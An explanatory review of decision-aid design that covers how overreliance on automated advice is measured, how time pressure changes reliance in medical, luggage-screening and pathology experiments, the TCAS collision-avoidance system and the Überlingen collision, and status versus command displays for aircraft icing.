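# Decision-aid designs that keep people in charge under pressure

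## What decision aids do and how overreliance is measured

A decision aid is a computer system that informs, advises or proposes while a person keeps the formal decision. Pilots and radiologists use such systems, as do doctors whose prescribing software alerts them when a dose looks dangerous. People and machines tend to make different mistakes, so each should catch some of the other's, but in practice people often follow an aid when it is wrong. Researchers first studied this in aviation and medicine, well before modern AI. Designers have tried many remedies: displays that describe the situation without recommending anything, aids that offer several options or show their uncertainty, controls over how much the machine does, and rules that require a person to approve or answer first. Judging these remedies requires care about what the aid does and how errors are counted.

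When a child arrives at the emergency department after a car crash, a physician may have only a minute or two to decide whether to transfuse blood. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a display to help with this decision and tested it with 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems. Each clinician worked through twelve cases based on real patients. A voice took about 90 seconds to read out the ambulance report and examination findings, and a countdown clock allowed 30 seconds more. In six of the cases, the display ended with two recommendations, one about transfusion and one about neurosurgery. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that each clinician received nine right ones and three wrong ones.

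### Stages and levels of automation

A machine can take over different parts of the physician's work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In the trauma room, a system that copies blood pressure and examination findings onto a screen gathers information. If it also marks the abnormal values and computes the probability that the child needs blood, it analyses that information. A system that displays "transfuse" chooses an action, and one that ordered the blood by itself would carry the action out.

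The difference between an aid that analyses and one that chooses is less clear than it looks. One physician whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed said of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Even so, a meta-analysis on the degree of automation found that the difference affects what happens when an aid fails.

The idea of levels is older than the four stages. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how operators could remotely control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles, and set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. From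 level 7 upwards the computer acts without first consulting the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program triggers a report at level 9. At level 10 it leaves the person out entirely.

The recommending display in the trauma room is at level 4, and most designs meant to keep people in charge fall between levels 2 and 6. Parasuraman and colleagues combined the two ideas by letting each stage have its own level, so a hospital could automate almost all information gathering and leave the choice to the physician. They also stressed that automation changes human work rather than just removing some of it. A physician with a recommending display has to judge the recommendation as well as the patient.

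More automation need not mean less human control, and one objection to a single ladder of automation levels is that it implies otherwise. For example, a monitor that automatically tracks a child's blood pressure takes work away from the physician and probably leaves her better able to decide.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and it is usually measured as the share of wrong advice that people follow. Underreliance means rejecting the aid when it is right, measured as the share of right advice that people reject. Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the machine. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the two terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who treated misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures.

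Automation bias, the tendency to use an aid's output in place of one's own checking, is a proposed reason for overreliance. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when a physician follows a display's recommendation to transfuse a child who does not need blood. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning of it, as when a physician doesn't investigate further and misses a child's internal bleeding because the display shows nothing unusual.

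Omission errors can outnumber commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants did prescribing tasks with and without automatic alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than people who had no alerts. Participants made somewhat more omission errors than commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions.

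The standard measure counts how often people follow wrong advice. A silent aid gives no advice to follow or reject, so this count leaves out omission errors unless the experimenter treats silence as advice. The problem did not arise in the transfusion experiment because the recommending display always ended with an explicit answer, but many real alarms don't give one.

### Why agreement rates and trust ratings mislead

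The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often the person's final answer matches the aid's, but this includes people who had already chosen that answer. In the transfusion experiment, a wrong recommendation appeared 71 times while the clinician was still working on the case. The final answer matched it 34 times, an apparent overreliance rate of 48 percent, but in 26 of those instances the clinician had picked that answer before the recommendation appeared. Of the 132 final answers that matched right recommendations, clinicians had likewise chosen 88 beforehand.

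A stricter measure counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the aid's. Among these cases, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) computes overreliance as the share of wrong advice cases in which the person switches to the aid's answer, and underreliance as the share of right advice cases in which the person does not switch. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also defines the level of reliance as the probability that the person adopts the aid's answer given that the two disagree, so reliance is undefined when they agree from the start.

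Applying this stricter count to the figures that Mastrianni and colleagues published reverses the result. Clinicians held a right answer in 31 instances when wrong advice appeared, and they switched to the wrong advice in only 2 (6 percent). They held a wrong answer in 66 instances when right advice appeared, and they kept it in 51 (77 percent). These clinicians follow bad advice about half the time by the first count but hardly ever by the stricter count, by which their main problem is ignoring good advice. The numbers are small and leave out everyone who had moved on before the advice arrived, but the difference between the two counts is too large to dismiss.

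The stricter count also has a problem, because it requires a first answer from the person, and asking for one is one of the remedies for overreliance. An experiment that measures reliance this way therefore changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. In 20 of them, people answered first and then saw the advice. Ten used the traditional definition of overreliance, which includes cases where a person makes the same mistake as the aid, and ten used a definition that excludes such cases, so "overreliance" can mean different things in different experiments. Another concern is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks outside their expertise.

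Asking people how much they trust an aid does not solve the problem of measuring overreliance. A person may rate a system highly mainly because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis point out, and someone who distrusts a system may have to use it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload, neither of which requires much trust. Questionnaires may also miss reliance that people don't notice in themselves. A surgical resident in the transfusion study said, "I think we quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously."

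### Counting errors and weighing them

Even when overreliance is measured accurately, a design that halves it may make decisions worse. In an invented example, an aid advises on 100 cases and is right in 80. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. Two designs present the same advice differently.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
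| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 30% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 78 |

Design B makes people more sceptical of the aid's advice, including good advice. They avoid 6 errors but make 12 new ones. They do worse than someone who always follows the aid, who would be right 80 times.

B could still be the better design, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *w* be the harm from following wrong advice once and *r* the harm from rejecting right advice once. The total harm is 12*w* + 4*r* under design A and 6*w* + 16*r* under design B. B does less harm only if 6*w* is greater than 12*r*, that is, if following wrong advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting right advice.

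The threshold also rises as the aid gets more accurate. If the aid were right in 95 cases and both designs kept the same percentages, design B would prevent 1.5 errors on average and add 14.25. Following wrong advice would then have to do 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice for design B to break even.

In the trauma room, it is not obvious which side of the threshold applies. A missed haemorrhage and a needless transfusion both harm the child, and either can result from following the aid or overruling it. For example, a bleeding child misses a needed transfusion if the physician accepts a wrong "no transfusion" or rejects a correct "transfuse". A hospital therefore needs to know in which direction its aid tends to err, which it can't learn from the overreliance figure alone.

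Guo and colleagues give a general argument for weighing errors by their payoff. They compare real decision-makers with an ideal one who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They attribute part of the shortfall to following the aid too often or too seldom, and the rest, which they call discrimination loss, to following it on the wrong occasions. In the 100 cases above, a person who followed the aid 80 times but chose those occasions at random would, on average, follow 64 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones, making only 68 correct decisions. That person needs help telling good advice from bad, and a general warning to be more careful would do little.

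Their framework also explains how people can appear to rely too much on an aid when they would score higher by always following it. If people follow 72 of an aid's 80 right recommendations and 15 of its 20 wrong ones, they get 77 cases right. Accepting wrong advice accounts for 15 of their 23 errors, which looks like overreliance, but they would have gotten 80 cases right by following the aid every time. Even an ideal decision-maker will follow some wrong recommendations, because nobody can spot them all.

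People fairly often score below the aid they are using. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after input from the machine, so the findings are largely about decision aids.

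The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments produced both outcomes with the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, an ability Guo and colleagues call discrimination.

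Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search and code the newer literature, and by 26 October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step. Results also varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average is much use for judging a particular aid. A pooled score also can't show whether the errors that people prevented were the serious ones.

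### What being in charge requires

If the aid is more accurate than the physician on average, leaving her the decision needs another justification, perhaps the harm particular errors could do or her legal responsibility for the patient. Both reasons assume that she can stop a bad recommendation, which her signature on the order does not establish. To actually be in charge, she must be able to notice an error, have an alternative, and have time to act on it.

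To notice an aid's error, a person needs evidence that doesn't come from the aid's conclusion. The clinicians in the transfusion experiment heard the examination findings for themselves and could compare them with the advice. A physician who saw only the word "transfuse" would have nothing to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors of a more capable system are more convincing, so better aids do not necessarily make errors easier to notice.

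People must be able to choose an alternative in practice, not only under the rules. Clinicians told Mastrianni and colleagues they worried that overruling a recommendation might have legal consequences and make their team distrust them. The surgical resident who suspected unconscious anchoring also expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. If a hospital lets physicians overrule the aid but makes them fear for their careers when they do, it meets only part of the second condition.

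Time is the condition designers can most easily overlook, because diagrams of who approves what don't show it. In the transfusion experiment, the advice came at the end of the spoken report, and in 134 of 408 instances the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Earlier advice would have reached more clinicians but would have been based on less information. Short deadlines also change how people weigh the advice they do see. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine proceeds unless someone objects. If the veto period ends while a physician is still reading the monitor, her silence counts as consent to a transfusion she has not had time to consider.

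## What time pressure does to people who use a decision aid

A typical decision aid recommends one answer, which the person can accept or reject. Under time pressure, people have less chance to catch the aid's mistakes, so we would expect them to follow more of them. But time pressure also worsens their unaided judgement, which can be a good reason to rely on the aid. Experiments have found both effects, though in some of them people followed the aid no more under time pressure than without it.

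A deadline puts pressure on people only if it is short compared with the time they would otherwise take. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people comparing two faces take five or six seconds when nobody hurries them. In one experiment it describes, accuracy was near 90 percent whether people saw the faces for two seconds or for as long as they liked, but about 60 percent when they saw them for a fifth of a second. In another, both novices and professional face examiners did worse with two seconds than with thirty.

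### Less search, less checking and less adjustment

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list well-known ways that people save time under pressure: acceleration (doing the same work faster), filtering (attending mainly to the information that seems most important) and omission (ignoring some information). People who filter or omit information, unlike those who only work faster, may miss the evidence that the aid is wrong. People under time pressure also tend to stick with one way of solving a problem, even a poor one.

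In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. A grey cover hid each image except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the bag they looked at. Some participants had ten seconds per bag and others had five.

The hurried participants searched faster, uncovering 14.7 percent of the image per second against 11.3 percent, but not fast enough to make up for having less time. They looked at less of each weapon-free bag before clearing it. Accuracy fell from 90.4 to 83.7 percent, mostly because of missed weapons rather than false alarms. Some of those misses may be timeouts, because a bag counted as cleared if the participant gave no answer.

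The hurried participants also relied more on habit. The researchers had put 70 percent of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. Participants with five seconds were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter, while those with ten seconds did equally well wherever the weapon was. Looking there first is a sensible shortcut, but it fails against a smuggler who knows about it.

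An aid also shortens the search. In half of the trials, participants saw a verdict on the bag, either "no threat" or "threat item", and they stopped searching empty bags sooner than they did without a verdict. Rieger and Manzey found a similar effect in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, where people searched a simulated medical image for target letters. Participants searched less under time pressure and less when they had an aid, which the researchers take as a sign that they followed the aid without checking it thoroughly.

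When the answer is a number, a person can also follow the aid partway. Someone who sees an aid's estimate before forming her own tends to stop adjusting too soon, so her answer ends up too close to the aid's. Psychologists call this anchoring, and a deadline can make her stop even sooner. It doesn't show up in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to transfuse, because the advice can't be followed partway, but it can matter a lot for doses and percentages.

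### When a check is worth the time

Skipping a check is not always a mistake, because checking takes time and delay can do harm of its own. A simple rule is that a check pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches the error, *L* is the harm done by an error that goes through, *k* is the harm done by each second of delay, and *t* is the check's length in seconds. The left side is the harm a check prevents on average, and the right side is the harm done by the delay.

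Suppose a physician uses an aid that is wrong one time in ten. A ten-second check catches 60 percent of its errors, and each error that gets through causes 100 units of harm. Checking then prevents 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 units of harm on average. If the patient is stable and each second of delay causes 0.2 units of harm, the check causes 2 units and is worth making. If the patient is bleeding heavily and each second causes 1 unit, the check causes 10 units, and the physician does better to follow the aid at once. The two options are equal when delay causes 0.6 units of harm per second.

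The same physician using the same aid has a different measured overreliance in each case. If she always follows advice she hasn't checked, she will follow 40 percent of the wrong advice about stable patients and all of the wrong advice about bleeding ones. An experimenter who looked only at that measure would conclude that pressure had impaired her judgement, even though she made the better choice both times.

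By the same rule, a more accurate aid is worth checking less often. If the aid were wrong only three times in a hundred, a check would prevent 1.8 units of harm on average, less than the 2 units it causes even with a stable patient. The physician would have good reason never to check, and would then miss the aid's rare errors.

The rule overstates the value of checking because a check can also lead people to reject good advice. Suppose the physician's check leads her to reject right advice 5 percent of the time, and each such mistake also loses 100 units. That adds an average loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units, which cuts the benefit from 6 units to 1.5, so the check is no longer worthwhile even with the stable patient. The rule also assumes that she knows how often the aid is wrong, which she may not know with a new aid or an unfamiliar kind of patient.

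The rule implies that people should check advice more when errors are more serious, but people don't follow it closely. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes took longer over their decisions, but they also tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, though this was a trend rather than a firm result. The trend suggests that people can spend extra time on a decision without using it to check the advice.

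### Screening luggage against the clock

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Participants worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with an aid of low reliability. In one experiment, the advice appeared before participants inspected the bag. Time pressure made decisions worse, and having an aid did not reduce the effect. In the other, participants inspected the bag, saw the advice and then made their final decision. Time pressure still worsened the decisions of people who worked alone, but not of those who had an aid, even the unreliable one.

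This gives some support for showing advice late. However, Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice first.

Time pressure did not improve decisions in either experiment, although it might have done so by making people defer to an aid that was better than they were. With or without pressure, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In the letter-search study, too, people with a highly reliable aid were always worse than the aid alone at telling images with a target from images without one, although the aid removed the harm from time pressure. These participants seem to have checked too little to contribute much themselves, yet still overruled the aid often enough to lose some of its accuracy.

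The aid in the 2021 study was right only 85 percent of the time. In each block of 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Participants were slightly less accurate with it (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent), and hurried participants showed no sign of depending on it more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that this was sensible, since the aid was no better than the people using it.

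That fairly describes the participants who had ten seconds, but not those who had five. Averaged over trials with and without the aid, the hurried participants were right 83.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than the aid, which was right 85 percent of the time. The gap is wider on a standard measure of the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones, on which the aid scored 2.59, the unhurried participants 2.81 and the hurried ones 1.96. Participants were slightly better than the aid with ten seconds but clearly worse with five, and they did not adjust how much they relied on it. If anything, the hurried participants relied on it too little.

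Other researchers have found that hurried people depend more on an aid, and that this can improve their performance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, and their overall performance benefited when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes the same pattern in earlier work by Rice and Keller. Operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while those under pressure followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better.

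Rieger and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The earlier experiments set much tighter deadlines, which may have left participants with only the aid to rely on. The task Rieger and colleagues used was also fairly easy, and their aid was only moderately reliable.

### More errors or larger ones

Professionals may behave differently from novices. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathology staff, including pathologists and residents. Participants estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers used the 25 percent threshold for one such test to judge whether an estimate was right or wrong.

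Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each session. The estimates came from a real AI and were highly accurate for only about half of the images.

On average, participants came closer to the true percentage with the AI. When unhurried, they missed it by 11.74 points with the AI and 13.55 without it. Under the countdown, they missed it by 12.23 points with the AI and 15.29 without it. Hurried participants with the AI were therefore more accurate than unhurried participants without it.

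The researchers counted an error as caused by the AI when someone's unaided estimate was on the right side of the 25 percent threshold and moved to the wrong side after wrong advice. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates (about 7 percent), with 19 among the 280 made under time pressure and 19 among the 280 made without it. By this count, time pressure did not make overreliance more frequent.

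The 7 percent is 38 of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. The usual overreliance rate, the share of wrong advice that participants followed, must therefore be higher. However, estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal from one occasion to the next, and nobody judged the images a second time without the AI. In some of the 38 cases where participants seem to have followed bad advice, they may just have changed their minds.

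The errors were larger under pressure, though. The final estimate was off by an average of 19.42 points in the 19 unhurried cases and 27.79 points in the 19 hurried ones. Participants also moved closer to the AI's number under pressure. The researchers measured this by dividing the distance a person moved from her earlier estimate by that distance plus the distance remaining to the AI's estimate. Someone who moved from 20 percent to 50 after seeing an AI estimate of 60 would score 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. In the cases where bad advice had overturned a right answer, the average score was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

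The difference in the size of the errors could easily be chance, because the cases were few and varied widely, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance. The evidence that hurried participants moved closer to the AI is stronger across all the images, including those where its advice was good. There, the average score rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, a statistically significant rise. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment, gives almost the same figures (0.48 and 0.54). It also reports that people who were more confident working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while people who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more.

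How much the larger errors matter depends on how the estimate is used. If a laboratory only wants to know whether a sample is above 25 percent, a wrong estimate of 30 does the same damage as a wrong estimate of 60. If a doctor uses the percentage itself, the size of the error matters, and the average error in these cases is 43 percent larger under pressure even though the number of cases is the same. An experiment that only counts how often people follow wrong advice would miss this increase.

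### Using the aid more often

Pressure can also change how often people turn to an aid. Boussemart and colleagues studied software for planning missile strikes, in which the user matches a limited number of missiles to a larger number of missions. The user can do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plan always obeys the strict rules, such as which warhead a mission needs, but it is usually not the best one.

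The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly university students. Each did one exercise with five minutes to plan and another in which new orders arrived after three and a half minutes. The new orders reversed the missions' priorities and left 90 seconds to make a new plan. The odds that participants would call on the computer were twice as high in the exercise with the late change (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Their overall scores and the sequence of steps they used were about the same in both exercises.

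This doesn't show that pressure raised overreliance. The computer's plans were imperfect but not wrong, so participants had no bad advice to resist. The change of orders also gave them a second planning job, and people with more planning to do may ask for more plans even without time pressure.

Several participants told the researchers afterwards that they should have used the computer when their orders changed, but had felt too rushed to think of it. The highest scorer in the hurried exercise trusted the computer, asked it for a new plan and then improved that plan by changing two missile assignments. For these users, the danger of time pressure was that they would keep planning slowly by hand when the computer could give them a decent plan with one click.

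Another reason short deadlines can make people rely less on a decision aid, rather than more as people fear, is that changing one's mind takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first answer for the AI's when they had more time to decide.

### A single command when only seconds remain

The case for a single recommendation is strongest when people have no time to consider anything else. The standard example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry to prevent mid-air collisions. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* that TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, bearing, altitude and closing speed. It then calculates how many seconds remain until each aircraft reaches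 its closest point.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS gives the pilots a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. They hear "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but not manoeuvre yet. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows at 35 seconds with a single instruction, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilots should respond within five seconds, without asking air traffic control. If the first manoeuvre isn't working, TCAS can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

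A set of options would be worse here because the two crews' manoeuvres must be compatible. When both aircraft carry the collision-avoidance system, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If each crew could choose, both might climb. A pilot who overrules her instruction because she thinks she knows better also breaks the assumption behind the other crew's instruction.

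The checking rule supports the same conclusion. Pilots usually climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, so each second of delay loses 25 feet of vertical separation. A check is also unlikely to catch an error, because the traffic display isn't precise enough for pilots to plan a manoeuvre from it, and at night they may see little through the window. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the instruction is quite likely to be wrong.

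On the scale of automation levels, TCAS counts as an aid that only suggests an action. The pilot still flies the aircraft and could refuse. In practice, aviation rules take away her discretion, and in 2002 those rules contradicted each other.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying toward each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their Swiss controller was working alone and moving between two screens to handle a late flight landing elsewhere. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone line. The FAA's timeline covers the last 50 seconds before the collision.

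| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instruction to climb in the Tupolev, to descend in the Boeing |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instruction to descend faster in the Boeing |
| 21:35:13 | Controller tells the Tupolev of traffic at "2 o'clock" |
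| 21:35:19 | Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent; the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instruction to climb faster in the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS and descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot said that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Five seconds before the collision the copilot repeated, "It says 'climb'". All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller had also told the Tupolev crew that the traffic was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was coming from the left.

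The Tupolev crew followed the controller's mistaken instruction instead of the correct TCAS advisory, so the collision was not a case of overreliance on a machine. The crew had a reason to follow the controller, because the aircraft's operations manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional one. The manufacturer's guide also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing operator's manual, by contrast, followed clear American guidance to obey the advisory. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators (BFU) listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes, along with the practice of leaving one controller alone at night.

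A single instruction saves time only if nobody has to decide whether to follow it. The Tupolev crew received conflicting orders from TCAS and the controller, and had 36 seconds to make a choice that TCAS is meant to spare pilots. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that TCAS's design "provides only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions.

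### How often pilots comply

Pilots often don't do what an instruction requires, even when the rule is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The study examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By the industry's standard method, pilots were correctly following only 37.9 percent of them after eight seconds. Among advisories that lasted at least twelve seconds, pilots were correctly following 55.1 percent at twelve seconds.

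The standard method is harsh because it doesn't account for what the aircraft was doing when the advisory came. An aircraft might be descending at 1,000 feet per minute when its crew is told to climb. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then pulls up at the expected rate, the aircraft will be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds, short of the required 1,500. The researchers therefore added a method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. By that method, pilots were following 55.0 percent of advisories after eight seconds, and in another 31.4 percent they were responding in the right direction but too weakly.

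For instructions to climb or descend, the most urgent kind, correct compliance never exceeded 33 percent by either method, even after sixteen seconds. Radar data on timing and vertical speed are imprecise, so the exact figures are uncertain, but measurement error alone seems unlikely to explain such a low result.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. One possible reason is lack of practice. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the study's first edition, reported one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flew 700 hours a year would see one about every nine years. Another possible reason is that many advisories come when there is no real danger. Two-thirds of them were instructions to level off, which TCAS can issue because an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude, even though the controller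 has separated the traffic correctly. Pilots who know this may be slower to respond.

In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) compared several ways to improve compliance. Pilots complied fully in 68 percent of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, so most of the lapses must have been brief. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme was effective. Having the aircraft respond automatically led to full compliance in more runs, but greatly reduced compliance when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus has since promoted a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly the manoeuvre correctly.

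## Aids that describe the situation without naming an action

When a collision is seconds away, pilots have no time to interpret a display, so TCAS gives them an instruction. Ice on an aircraft usually builds up more slowly, and the right response depends on where it is. If ice makes the wings stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If it makes the tailplane stall, she should do nearly the opposite, pulling back and retracting the flaps. An aid could show pilots where the ice is and let them choose the response, or it could tell them what to do.

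*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder compared these two designs. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking caused by ice. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a "status" display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a "command" display that showed how to respond. The information on the displays was right 70 percent of the time.

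Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate and did harm when they were not. Across the two displays, pilots stalled 18 percent of the time with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information, compared with 30 percent for pilots without an aid. Inaccurate information did more harm when pilots used the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

These figures imply that an aid that is right 70 percent of the time is worse than none. Pilots using it would stall in 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for unaided pilots. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to match the unaided rate. This estimate is rough because it pools two displays and comes from a small group of pilots. It also assumes that people would treat a more reliable aid the same way, when they would probably check it less.

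The status display left the choice of response to the pilots, but it made the diagnosis for them, and they had little means of checking that diagnosis. Bragg and colleagues report a survey in which 93 percent of 386 regional airline pilots said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot always see the tailplane. A pilot who believes a false report of tailplane ice can reason correctly from it and still choose the wrong response. The pilots also had to land the aircraft while using the display, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

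Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, more cautiously suggest a command display when pilots must respond at once, even if it is sometimes wrong, and a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. In a stall close to the ground, pilots must respond at once and a wrong action would be very serious, so this advice doesn't settle which display to use.

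### What the person still has to work out

A situation display and a single recommendation can start from the same data, but they differ in how much the machine does before the person takes over.

| Setting | What enters the aid | Situation display | Single recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | Ice sensors and changes in how the aircraft flies | "Ice on tailplane" | "Retract flaps" |
| Trauma room | Vital signs and examination findings | Falling blood pressure, marked as abnormal | "Transfuse" |
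| Emergency call | The caller's account | "Possible violence" | "Send police" |

A person using a situation display has to get from the third column to the fourth by herself. A display that marks the permissible routes is an option set, because it completes part of that step for her.

A person who chooses the action herself can use information the machine lacks. For instance, the physician may know that the child's blood pressure fell just after a sedative. If the aid said "transfuse" instead, she could still raise that objection, but she would first have to work out which findings might justify a transfusion and then ask whether those findings are right. People are likely to skip that under a deadline.

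Whether the extra step is worth having depends on how well she does it. Suppose that she accepts whatever the aid shows unless she notices a mistake. The situation display then leads to more right actions if

(1 − *q*) × (*s* − *c*) > *q* × (*r* − *h*)

Here *q* is the chance that the aid assesses the situation correctly. If it does, *r* is the chance that its recommendation is right, and *h* is the chance that the person chooses the right action herself. If the assessment is wrong, *s* is the chance that she still acts correctly with the situation display, and *c* is the chance that she does so with the recommendation. The left side is the advantage of the situation display when the assessment is wrong, and the right side is its disadvantage when the assessment is right.

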